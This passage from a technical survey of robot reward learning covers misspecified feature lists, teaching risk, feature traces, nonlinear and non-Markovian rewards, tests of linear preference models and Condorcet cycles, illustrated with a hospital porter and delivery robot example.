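Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature once may struggle again. *Asking Smarter Questions*, a second paper by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. As with earlier methods that combine demonstrations and comparisons, poor demonstrations can leave a misleading prior that takes several comparisons to correct.

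Merker and colleagues edit the prior before asking anything. They summarise the belief from the demonstrations as a Gaussian, which has a mean and a spread for each weight, and then treat each group of features differently. Suppose the delivery robot also counts the posters it passes:

| Feature | Diagnosis | Weight after the demonstrations | Weight in the edited prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Well taught | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
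| Distance from people | Neglected | −0.1 ± 0.1 | No preferred value |
| Posters passed | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

The learner keeps its estimate of the weight on time, discards its estimate for distance, and assumes that posters don't matter. A language model judges each feature ten times, and the more often it calls posters irrelevant, the firmer this assumption is. If all ten judgements call them irrelevant, the spread of the learner's estimate for posters is 0.1, the same as for a typical well-taught feature, and if only six do, it is 0.13. The learner then picks the questions with the highest information gain. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about distance, so it mostly asks about pairs of runs that differ in distance.

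The robot can also tell the person to focus on the neglected feature when comparing two runs. The learner then assumes the person ignores everything else, so the chance of each answer depends only on w₂ and the difference in distance.

Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a coffee cup past a laptop and another carrying a sharp utensil near a stove. In each scene, a person stood nearby and the learner had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, for 20 combinations in all. Averaged over these combinations, the edited prior did 13.0% better than ordinary preference learning after 5 questions and 11.3% better after 10. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 questions, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

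A version that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero improved less, so much of the gain came from discarding incorrect estimates of the neglected features' weights. When the method wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded a correct estimate, so it performed worse at first and needed several answers to recover what the demonstrations had already shown.

### When explanations stop helping

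Telling simulated people what to focus on made little difference when the teacher had neglected two features. When the teacher had neglected only one, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse.

The decline comes from how the neglected feature trades off against the others. Take a porter with weights (0.8, 0.5) who compares policy A, at (10, 0), with policy B, at (0, 10). The porter prefers A, by 8 to 5, but picks B when asked to focus on distance. From that answer the learner can infer that distance is good, but not how much time it is worth. As more of these answers arrive, the learner's estimate of w₂ keeps rising. The method limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so once w₂ reaches 0.8, w₁ can be at most 0.6. The learner then wrongly ranks B above A. Ordinary questions would have corrected this, because the porter would have chosen A.

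Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again once the neglected feature is resolved, but they leave open when to do so and whether changing the instructions partway would confuse people.

In their study, 12 people each answered ten questions per task, with either the ordinary or the edited prior, and with or without an explanation. The edited prior and the explanation improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and the two together did best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. The study stopped at ten questions, so it can't show whether a decline would have followed. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. If people keep the other features in mind, their answers still contain some information about trade-offs, but the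 learner will misinterpret it because it assumes they ignored those features.

Neither study with people tested the diagnosis. In the first, the robot always named the right feature. In the second, a simulated teacher produced the faulty demonstrations, and the learner received the correct list of neglected features. How well variance reveals neglect in real people's demonstrations is still unknown.

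The language model's filter could also work poorly for people with unusual concerns, because it estimates what a typical person would want. If a porter has a good reason to avoid posters, ordinary comparisons can gradually overcome the prior that posters don't matter, but comparisons with an explanation can't, because the learner then leaves posters out of its model of the answers.

### Teaching risk

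An edited prior doesn't help if the feature isn't on the list. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much a learner can lose in that case. The teacher's reward is w* · φ(s), where w* has length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that may drop some features or blend several into one.

A learner that matches the teacher's feature expectations as it sees them makes Aμ_L equal to Aμ_T. The difference μ_T − μ_L can still be large, as long as it lies in a direction h that A turns into zero. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as the most reward that one unit of such a hidden difference can be worth:

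```
ρ = max of w* · h,   over all h with Ah = 0 and ‖h‖ ≤ 1
```

ρ equals the length of the part of w* that lies in the hidden directions. If the learner sees some features unchanged and misses the rest, ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the features it misses.

In practice, the learner only matches the visible features to within some error ε. To bound its loss, split μ_T − μ_L into a hidden part h and a part u at right angles to all hidden directions:

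```
|V(teacher) − V(learner)| = |w* · h + w* · u|
                          ≤ ρ ‖h‖ + ‖u‖
                          ≤ ρ · (diameter) + ε / σ
```

The second line uses the definition of ρ for the hidden part and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for the other part. The diameter is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, so h can't be longer than that. The number σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a vector perpendicular to the hidden directions. Since Au is shorter than ε, u must be shorter than ε/σ. More careful matching shrinks only the second term.

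For a porter with w* = (0.6, 0.8) and a robot that measures only time saved, the hidden direction is distance and the risk ρ is 0.8. The porter values policy B at 8, A at 6, C at 5.6 and D at 0. B and D both save no time, so the robot cannot tell them apart. After watching the porter demonstrate B, it may choose D, standing in the doorway, and lose 8, which is exactly ρ times the hidden difference of 10. The general bound is looser, at about 11.3, because it uses the distance of 14.1 between A and B.

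A single sensor can do much better if it measures the right combination of features. If the robot saw only the sum of time and distance, the risk would be about 0.14. It would confuse policies A and B, but the porter values them almost equally.

A robot that infers a weight from the porter's demonstration does no better than one that matches features. The only nonzero weights on time that make B optimal are negative, so the robot would conclude that the porter dislikes saving time, when the true weight is 0.6. In other environments, no weights would fit. Haug and colleagues prove that this happens when the reachable feature expectations form a region with a smooth boundary and the risk is above zero. The truly best policy is then suboptimal under every nonzero reward the learner can represent, so a perfect teacher appears to make mistakes. The smaller the risk, the smaller these apparent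 mistakes can be.

### When the best demonstration is a poor lesson

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The learner can only detect whether the agent is in the middle cell.

The best policy goes to the right end and alternates between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. Its mirror image goes to the left end and loses 0.75 per step. The two policies spend the same time in the middle cell, so a learner that matches what it sees could learn either.

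Now suppose the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between it and the cell to its right. This earns only 0.25 per step, but its mirror image loses only 0.25. These are the only two deterministic policies that match the second lesson, just as the first two are the only ones that match the first. The second lesson is therefore safer. The optimal demonstration depends more on the difference between left and right, which the learner can't see, so a learner that gets it backwards loses more reward.

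The second lesson is better only in the worst case. A learner that chose between the matching policies by coin toss would earn zero on average after either lesson, and one that happened to choose correctly would earn more after the optimal demonstration. A teacher who knows about the blind spot would do best to fix it.

Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher add features from a fixed list, which might represent the sensors available for a robot. At each step, the teacher adds the feature that lowers the risk most. In 100 random gridworlds with 100 true features and 70 teachable ones, this method worked much better than adding features at random. It did nearly as well as simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature and choosing the best, but the simulations took far longer and required knowing how the learner learns.

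In the same kind of gridworld, learners' results varied less as the risk fell, as the theory suggests. But many learners did well even at fairly high risk, especially when future rewards counted for nearly as much as immediate ones. In that case, a learner that knows of one good place, however distant, can do well without knowing about the others. The bound is therefore a poor guide to typical performance. Calculating the risk also requires knowing w* and exactly what the learner sees. A porter who can't state the weights of two features is unlikely to know the weight of a third that the robot has never measured.

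### Noticing that nothing fits

The learner can look for signs that a feature is missing. If a competent person seems to act inefficiently under every weight vector, the person may be pursuing something the features don't capture. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to physical corrections. In one example, a robot arm carries a cup too close to a person, who pushes it away. The robot has no feature for distance to the person, but the push also happens to lower the arm, so an ordinary learner infers that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

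To avoid this, the robot compares the actual push u with the gentlest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

```
confidence = k / ( 2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) )
```

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two, sideways and down, and the robot's only feature is height above the table. If someone pushes 3 units sideways and 1 unit down, a push of 1 unit straight down would have had the same effect on height. The confidence is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11, so the person probably wasn't correcting the height. If the push were 0.3 units sideways and 1 unit down, the confidence would be about 11, and the person probably was correcting the height.

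The researchers recorded corrections from 12 people, for which they knew the intended feature, to learn what confidence to expect when that feature is on the robot's list and when it isn't. This lets the robot estimate the probability p that a new correction concerns something it knows about. It then updates its weights by

```
w ← w + α p Δ
```

where Δ is the change in the feature totals and α is the size of the step. With p = 1 this is the ordinary update, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push.

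In a second experiment, 12 participants corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, scaling the update by p brought its behaviour significantly closer to what the participants had been told to aim for. Participants also reported less need to undo unwanted changes. When the robot had the feature, it did equally well with and without the scaling. But scaling only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing, so the person still can't get it to keep its distance.

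*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to whole demonstrations. Its learner keeps a joint belief about the direction of w and a confidence β, which measures how closely the person seems to follow those weights. The learner fixes the length of w at 1 so that only β reflects the person's consistency.

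In one example, a robot arm moves cups and has features for efficiency, height above the table and distance to a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of staying close to the table, the learner favours the right weights with high confidence. After a real person's rougher demonstration of the same task, it still finds the right weights but is less confident. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, for which it has no feature, it spreads its belief over all the weights at the lowest confidence. If every weight vector is most plausible at a confidence below some threshold, the robot can stop and ask for help or ignore the input.

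A missing feature doesn't always produce low confidence. If the porter demonstrates C, which saves 4 units of time, to the delivery robot that measures only time, no weight makes C the best option. The best-fitting confidence is about 0.03, which is close to random behaviour, so the robot would flag a problem. But if the porter repeatedly demonstrates B, a weight of −1 with very high confidence explains the choice well, and the robot would be sure of a weight with the wrong sign.

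Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's behaviour. They expect this to happen more often with richer feature sets, which can explain almost any single demonstration. The remedy is to collect more varied input until no weights can explain all of it. Even then, the learner's low confidence doesn't necessarily mean a feature is missing, because the person may have been careless or may combine the known features in a way that no weighted sum can express.

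### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once a robot detects that it lacks a feature, it can ask the person to teach it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to do this, the feature trace, in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. To teach a robot about the distance to a laptop, the person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it steadily away to a comfortable distance. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions.

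The method, FERL, trains a small neural network to output the new feature. Each earlier state in a trace should score higher than each later one, so a trace of 39 states provides 741 ordered pairs. The network learns from these with the Bradley–Terry model, applied to feature values instead of rewards. It also learns to give all traces similar starting values and similar ending values. The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates the weight using the earlier correction it couldn't explain.

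Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing. They compared it with deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. Both methods had the known features, but the comparison method had more data, averaging 61 states per demonstration against 39 per trace. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, and it led to better trajectories. A demonstration has to teach both what matters and how much, and it rarely passes through bad states. With a trace, the person isolates one feature and deliberately starts where the arm shouldn't be.

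Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. On average, their features were far better than untrained ones but less accurate than an expert's, although the difference from the expert's wasn't statistically significant. Rewards that used these features were more accurate than the comparison method's, even though that method learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, and all the participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach, whereas someone who has just pushed a robot away may find it harder to say what was wrong. The researchers doubt that people could use traces to teach an abstract feature such as comfort.

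The network also picked up accidental correlations when its input combined the positions of the objects and the robot's joints with the orientation of the robot's hand. The researchers therefore gave it only the positions or only the orientation, depending on the feature.

### Later alternatives

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, removed the need for a feature list. Their learner trains neural networks to map states directly to rewards. It makes many slightly altered copies of each demonstration or correction and learns to score the person's version above the copies. It can also learn from comparisons, and uses any features the designer has as extra inputs.

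Mehta and Losey compared their method with FERL and with Coactive, a method that assumes its feature list is complete. Simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks, giving 20 demonstrations and corrections per task. FERL also received ten traces for each missing feature.

| What the robot knew | How the method without a required feature list did |
|---|---|
| All the features | Similar on one task, worse than FERL on another, and worse than both on the third |
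| All but one | Better than FERL on all three tasks and better than Coactive on two |
| None | Better than both on all three tasks |

A correct feature list therefore helps, but an incomplete one can be worse than none. The second result seems to conflict with the FERL experiments, in which teaching a feature separately beat learning the whole reward at once. But the two groups compared FERL with different methods. Mehta and Losey's method learns from corrections as well as demonstrations, and the altered copies give it many more comparisons to learn from. Each group also found that its own method did best. Mehta and Losey tested theirs with 15 real participants, but compared it only with other methods that don't use features.

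Without a feature list, though, nobody can look up whether the robot takes noise into account.

Other researchers have kept the features and asked people about them more directly. In a 2024 method by Peng and colleagues, as described by Merker and colleagues, people say which trajectory they prefer and which features make it preferable. Designers can also have a language model propose features from a description of the task, which makes it easy to get a long list but doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

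Merker and colleagues' method assumes that the list of features contains everything that matters. Suppose the porter takes detours to avoid rattling past sleeping patients, and the robot has no feature for noise. Time saved will vary from run to run, depending on who is asleep, so the variance test may flag time as a feature the porter neglected. The robot would then ask the porter to pay more attention to time, when it should ask about noise.

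## When values are not a weighted sum of the features

A learner can have every feature that matters and still misunderstand a person whose values are not a weighted sum of them. The reward at each step may be a curved function of the features, for instance because the first metre between the robot and a patient matters more than the tenth. In that case, feature matching loses a limited amount of value. It can lose all of the value if the person judges each run as a whole, so that the value of saving time depends on how much distance the robot kept from the patient over the same run.

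### Curved rewards at each step

Suppose the person's true reward is a weighted sum plus a residual e(s), which is never larger than e_max in either direction. Let π̃ be a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's. The difference in value has two parts:

```
V(π̃) − V(π_E) =   w · (μ(π̃) − μ_E)
                 + E[ Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) | π̃ ] − E[ Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) | π_E ]
```

The first line is at most ε, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before. In the second line, each expected total is at most e_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = e_max/(1 − γ) in size. In the worst case the two totals have opposite signs, so

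```
|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| ≤ ε + 2 e_max / (1 − γ)
```

Abbeel and Ng give the extra loss only in O-notation, which hides the factor 2/(1 − γ). That factor is 20 when γ = 0.9 and 200 when γ = 0.99. Syed and Schapire include the factor explicitly in the guarantee for their game-theoretic algorithm and call the largest residual the "representation error" of the features. More demonstrations and more rounds reduce ε, but not the term containing the representation error.

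A small example reaches the bound. Let the porter's reward at each step be half the time saved plus half the square root of the distance kept. The closest weighted sum is half of each feature plus a constant of 0.0625, and the constant adds the same amount to every policy. The robot can spend its runs in three ways:

| What the robot does at every step | Features | True reward | Closest weighted sum | Residual |
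|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurries past people | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5625 | −0.0625 |
| Stays well clear | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5625 | −0.0625 |
| Hurries but leaves a small gap | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.5625 | +0.0625 |

The porter demonstrates the third, which is worth 6.25 over a whole run when γ = 0.9. A learner can match the porter's feature expectations exactly by hurrying on three quarters of its runs and staying clear on the rest. This mixture is worth 5, so the loss is 1.25, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.0625 / 0.1.

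Most losses will be smaller than this bound. To reach it, the expert has to spend every step where the residual is highest and the learner every step where it is lowest, and e_max is taken over all states, including those that neither visits. The average loss per step is at most 2e_max however long the run, so it stays small when the reward is only slightly nonlinear in the features. A missing feature also adds to the residual, and may make e_max large.

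### A porter who wants both

Now suppose the porter values a run at the smaller of its two totals. This porter has no use for a robot that arrives quickly but frightens patients, or for a considerate robot that never arrives. For simplicity, assume every run of a policy has that policy's totals. Policy C, at (4, 4), is then worth 4, while A, B and D, at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), are each worth 0.

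The porter demonstrates C. A learner that matches feature expectations can follow the max-margin method's mixture of 40% A, 40% B and 20% D, which also averages (4, 4). But every run of A, B or D is worth 0 to the porter, so the mixture matches C's averages exactly and has none of its value. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers every weighted sum of the totals, but the porter values the smaller of the two totals, which is not a weighted sum.

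Inferring weights from the demonstration doesn't work either. For C to be optimal, it must be worth at least as much as each alternative:

```
C against A:   4w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 10w₁     so  w₂ ≥ 1.5w₁
C against B:   4w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 10w₂     so  w₁ ≥ 1.5w₂
C against D:   4w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 0        so  w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0
```

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. Together with the third, this means w₁ + w₂ = 0, and the only weights that also satisfy the first two are w = (0, 0).

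Comparisons can do more harm, because the learner may receive only some of them. Suppose it asks the porter to compare C with A, then C with B, and the porter truthfully prefers C both times. The first two conditions now hold strictly, which forces both weights to be negative. The feasible directions span only 23 degrees, so the learner appears to have learned a lot from two questions. With weights of (−0.5, −0.5), C is worth −4, A and B are worth −5, and D is worth 0, so the robot goes and stands in the doorway.

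If the learner then asks about C and D, the porter again prefers C, and no nonzero weights fit all three answers. A learner that uses half-spaces has to stop there. One that uses the Bradley–Terry model treats some of the answers as mistakes. By symmetry its two weights are equal, so call them both v. C's reward minus A's is then −2v, as is C's minus B's, and C's minus D's is 8v. The log probability of the three answers is

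```
2 log σ(−2v) + log σ(8v),     where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))
```

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(2v) = 2σ(−8v), so v is about 0.12. The fitted weights rank A and B above C and predict that the porter will choose C over A only 44% of the time.

| Policy | Porter's value | Reward after two answers, w = (−0.5, −0.5) | Reward after three, w = (0.12, 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −5 | 1.2 |
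| B | 0 | −5 | 1.2 |
| C | 4 | −4 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these learners end up with behaviour that the porter values at 0, even though the porter was consistent, the features were right and every answer was true.

### Balance in each run, or balance on average

One might hope to rescue the porter's preference with a cleverer reward for each step. Suppose a run has two halves of equal length, separated by a lift. In each half, the robot can either save 4 units of time or keep 4 units of distance:

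| First half | Second half | Totals | Porter's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Time | (8, 0) | 0 |
| Distance | Distance | (0, 8) | 0 |
| Time | Distance | (4, 4) | 4 |
| Distance | Time | (4, 4) | 4 |

Any per-step reward gives each half a score that doesn't depend on the other half. The first two runs contain the same four halves as the last two, so both pairs must have the same total reward. But the porter prefers each of the last two runs to each of the first two, so no per-step reward can fit these preferences. The right action after the lift depends on what the robot did before it, and a reward based on the current state can't account for that.

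Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if the ranking of policies depends only on the expected total of each feature, a per-step reward can reproduce that ranking only if some weighted sum of the features can. This holds even if the reward can take a separate value for every state and action. Under any per-step reward, choosing between two policies by coin toss is worth the average of their values. If a policy's value also depends only on its expected totals, then averaging the totals must average the value, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) has this property.

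Three rules that sound sensible for a hospital are to put distance first and use time saved only to break ties, to save as much time as possible once distance reaches a set level, and to maximise the smaller expected total. By the theorem, no per-step reward ranks policies in any of these ways, except in special cases, such as when one expected total is always the smaller. For example, no per-step reward can rank a mixture above every policy in it, but the third rule does. It gives A and B a score of 0 each, and gives an even mixture of them a score of 5, because the mixture's expected totals are (5, 5).

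The third rule resembles the porter's, and neither has weights for the learner to find, but the two lead to different behaviour. Someone who wants balance on average prefers the mixture of A and B to C, by 5 to 4, whereas the porter, who wants balance in every run, values the mixture at 0. Feature matching is safe for the first person because policies with equal expected totals have equal value under any function of those totals, linear or not. It fails for the porter because two policies can have the same average totals even if one produces steady totals across runs and the other produces extremes.

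The theorem requires a reward to put all policies in the right order. A weaker requirement is that the reward make one chosen policy optimal, and some per-step reward can do this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate require the full order because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the flawed policies the learner does find. A reward that only picks out the demonstrated policy also gives the learner little that it couldn't get from copying that policy.

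### When a weighted sum is justified

Decision analysts have a test for whether someone's values add up, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. As Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, define it, features are additively independent if a person cares only about the chances of each feature's values taken separately, and not about which values occur together. The porter could be offered two coin tosses:

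| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Second gamble | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |

Suppose a porter can save 4 units of time and keep 4 units of distance. One gamble gives both benefits or neither, with equal probability. A second gives exactly one of them, with each equally likely. Under any weights, both gambles are worth 2w₁ + 2w₂, so someone with a linear reward is indifferent. A porter who wants both benefits, and so values an outcome by the smaller one, values the first gamble at 2 and the second at 0. Someone who is content with either benefit would choose the second. A clear preference for either gamble therefore rules out a weighted sum, and the learner doesn't need to estimate the weights to see this.

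This is a stricter condition than always wanting more of each feature. In Bacchus and Grove's example, a person gives a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. Health and wealth each raise utility whether or not the person has the other. But if all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility is 2, while an even chance of having both or neither gives 2.5. The chances of health and of wealth are one half in both cases, so the extra utility comes from having them together.

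Passing the test doesn't quite justify weights. Peter Fishburn proved in 1965, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, that someone who is indifferent between all such pairs of gambles has a utility of the form

```
u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)
```

Each uᵢ can be any function of its own feature, including a curved one. Getting to w · x also requires the person to be indifferent between a guaranteed 5 units of time and a coin toss for 10 or 0, and likewise for other amounts and features. Many people would take the guaranteed 5. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. They prove that no per-step reward, linear or not, can express this kind of caution about a run's total reward.

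Real answers will be less tidy than the theory, because nobody is exactly indifferent and gambles are harder to judge than certain outcomes. But the test needs only a few questions, so a learner that plans to ask a hundred about weights could use some of them to check whether a weighted sum describes the person's values at all.

Even when some features interact, the others may still contribute additively. Noise might matter more at night, for example, so that noise and the hour have to be valued together, while at any given hour noise and distance contribute separately. Bacchus and Grove call this conditional additive independence. They draw a graph that joins the features that interact, and the graph determines which functions make up the utility. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so an unrestricted utility takes 1,022 numbers to specify once its zero point and scale are fixed.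 That drops to 14 if the features interact only in five separate pairs, and to nine if they don't interact at all.

### Putting the curve into the features

The usual defence of linear rewards is that anything nonlinear can become a feature. In the health and wealth example, utility equals 2 for health, plus 1 for wealth, plus 2 for having both. If "both" is added as a third feature, utility becomes a weighted sum of the features. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, noting that their results assume linearity in the chosen features, not in the raw attributes of an outcome. Shi and Knox trace the defence to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. They add that linear rewards are easier to interpret, and that successor features and their own method of cutting the feasible region depend on linear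 rewards.

The argument is correct, but extra features increase the amount of data needed and make the weights harder to identify. Twenty features have 20 squares and 190 pairwise products, which makes 230 features in all. The number of questions in Shi and Knox's method grows slightly faster than the number of features, so the learner would need more than 11 times as many questions. Feature matching is less affected, because the newer bound on the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. At 95% confidence, the bound rises by a bit over a third.

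For the porter who wants both, the product of the two totals would be a suitable feature, since it is 16 for C and 0 for A, B and D. But this feature depends on the whole run and can't be split into per-step rewards. If the robot saves time before the lift and keeps its distance after it, the product of the two features is zero at every step, so the per-step products add up to 0 instead of 16.

A learner that only compares finished runs can use the product as a third feature, and a positive weight on it then explains all three of the porter's answers. Planning is harder because temporal-difference learning, successor features and ordinary reinforcement learning all build up value one step at a time. They can handle the new feature only if the state includes the totals so far. Leaving discounting aside, the reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the product.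 But if a robot with 1,000 possible positions tracks each of the two totals to the nearest hundredth of its range, it has 10 million states.

Someone also has to think of the right feature. In their 2004 paper, Abbeel and Ng named nonlinear rewards and automatic feature construction as important open problems. Later researchers have tried replacing the weighted sum.

### Mini-golf with a flexible reward

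In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) kept a short list of trajectory features but let the reward be almost any smooth function of them. They modeled the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, instead of a set of weights. Each comparison raises the likely reward of trajectories that resemble the preferred one and lowers it for those that resemble the other. As with linear rewards, the learner picks the question with the highest expected information gain.

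They first tested the method on simulated people in a driving task with four features and a throwing task with two. When the true reward contained squares and products of the features, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than the linear model, whose results varied widely depending on how close the true reward was to linear. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up within the 200 questions.

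Ten people then taught a real robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, which the robot didn't know. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the two features. A linear reward can favour fast or slow shots and left or right ones, so its best shot is always near a corner of the range. It can't make a target in the middle the best choice, for the same reason that no weights make C the only best policy.

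| Method, after 15 questions | Accuracy on new comparisons | Rating of the robot's best shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, informative questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 74% | 6.9 |

The difference in ratings is more striking than the difference in accuracy. Each person answered only five test questions, so accuracies of 74% and 62% are 37 and 31 correct answers out of 50. But a reward that predicts most comparisons can still have its maximum in the wrong place, and the robot acts on that maximum. The linear model did well only when a person's favourite target was near an edge.

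The task was designed to be hard for the linear model. Bıyık and colleagues note that a linear reward could have expressed any scoring of the targets if its features had been the distances to each target. But the designers would then have needed to know where the targets were, and the robot would have had to learn eight weights instead of two. The Gaussian process avoids this work when there are only a few features, but it becomes slow to compute when there are many. The researchers also still had to choose speed and angle as the features.

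### Testing linearity on people's choices

Nobody designed the preferences in the datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues used to check their own assumption. They took four collections of real choices between two options: which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare (from a large online survey called Moral Machine), and which of two chatbot responses is better. For each person, they fitted a linear model and a quadratic one, which adds the square of every feature. They then tested both on choices they had held back:

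| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic | Log loss, linear | Log loss, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 0.285 | 0.263 |
| Food donation | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.447 | 0.542 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.005 | 2.024 |
| Chatbot responses | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 0.512 | 0.544 |

Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better, and confident mistakes increase it sharply.

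The quadratic model was better on both measures only on the kidney dataset, where it did better for 56 of 77 people. That dataset has by far the most answers per person. It also contains repeated questions, and people changed their answer to 6.9% of them, so no model of an individual could get more than 93.1% of those questions right. The linear model got 89.9% and the quadratic model 92.5%. So where there was enough data to look for curves, people's preferences were curved, and adding squared terms closed most of the gap between the linear model and the 93.1% limit.

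On the food and Moral Machine data, the extra terms made predictions worse overall, helping only 3 of 19 people and 1 of 200, respectively. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. These results don't show that people's values are linear. On Moral Machine, even the linear model had a worse log loss than the 0.693 scored by giving every choice a probability of 50%. With 20 features and 69 noisy answers per person, there is barely enough data to estimate the linear weights, let alone test for anything beyond them. On the chatbot data, the quadratic model was right more often than the linear one but too confident when it was wrong, and the 15 features were already a nonlinear summary of the text.

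Squared terms let a feature's value level off or accelerate, but each feature still contributes separately. These results therefore help test whether each uᵢ is a straight line, but they provide little evidence about additive independence. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested interactions only on Moral Machine, by adding the products of all pairs of features. Accuracy fell to 58.1%, but a drop would be expected with 190 extra terms and so few answers, whether or not people's preferences contain interactions. The kidney data would have allowed a better test because they have only ten possible pairs.

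They also asked how much total welfare would be lost if people's utilities were really quadratic and a system acted on the linear estimates. The loss was 1.1% for kidneys, and the largest loss was 4.0%, for chatbot responses. The two models usually disagree only when the options are close in value, so a wrong choice usually loses little. This is reassuring for systems that choose between options someone else has supplied. It is less reassuring for a robot that searches through all its possible policies, because the search leads to extreme options like A and B, where a straight line and a curve differ most. Also, none of the four tasks involved totals that build up over a run.

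### When a group's preferences fit no reward

All of this concerns one person, whose preferences some function of the whole run could still describe. When a learner pools answers from several people, there may be no such function. Suppose a hospital has three routes with three features, and the porter cares only about time, a nurse only about distance and a patient only about quiet:

| Route | Time saved | Distance kept | Quiet |
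|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The porter ranks the routes X, Y, Z, the nurse ranks them Y, Z, X, and the patient ranks them Z, X, Y. Each has a linear reward, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with these same proportions to show what happens to a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a reward difference of log 2. Going round the cycle, the reward differences have to satisfy

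```
what the answers require:     log 2 + log 2 + log 2 = 3 log 2
what any reward allows:       (R_X − R_Y) + (R_Y − R_Z) + (R_Z − R_X) = 0
```

No reward function can do this, whether it is a weighted sum, a Gaussian process or a neural network. The best fit gives all three routes the same reward, so it predicts a 50% chance of choosing either route in every pair.

Richer features don't help. Suppose the learner's features can't distinguish X from Z. Two thirds of people prefer X to Y and one third prefer Z to Y, so the learner's data average to an even split, which equal rewards fit perfectly. The data have lost information but contain no contradiction. Adding a feature that separates X from Z restores the information and reveals the cycle, but in this example the total error stays the same. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's error always divides into these two parts, one from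 differences that the features don't capture and one from preferences that no reward can fit. As features become richer, a lower limit on the first part falls and a lower limit on the second rises.

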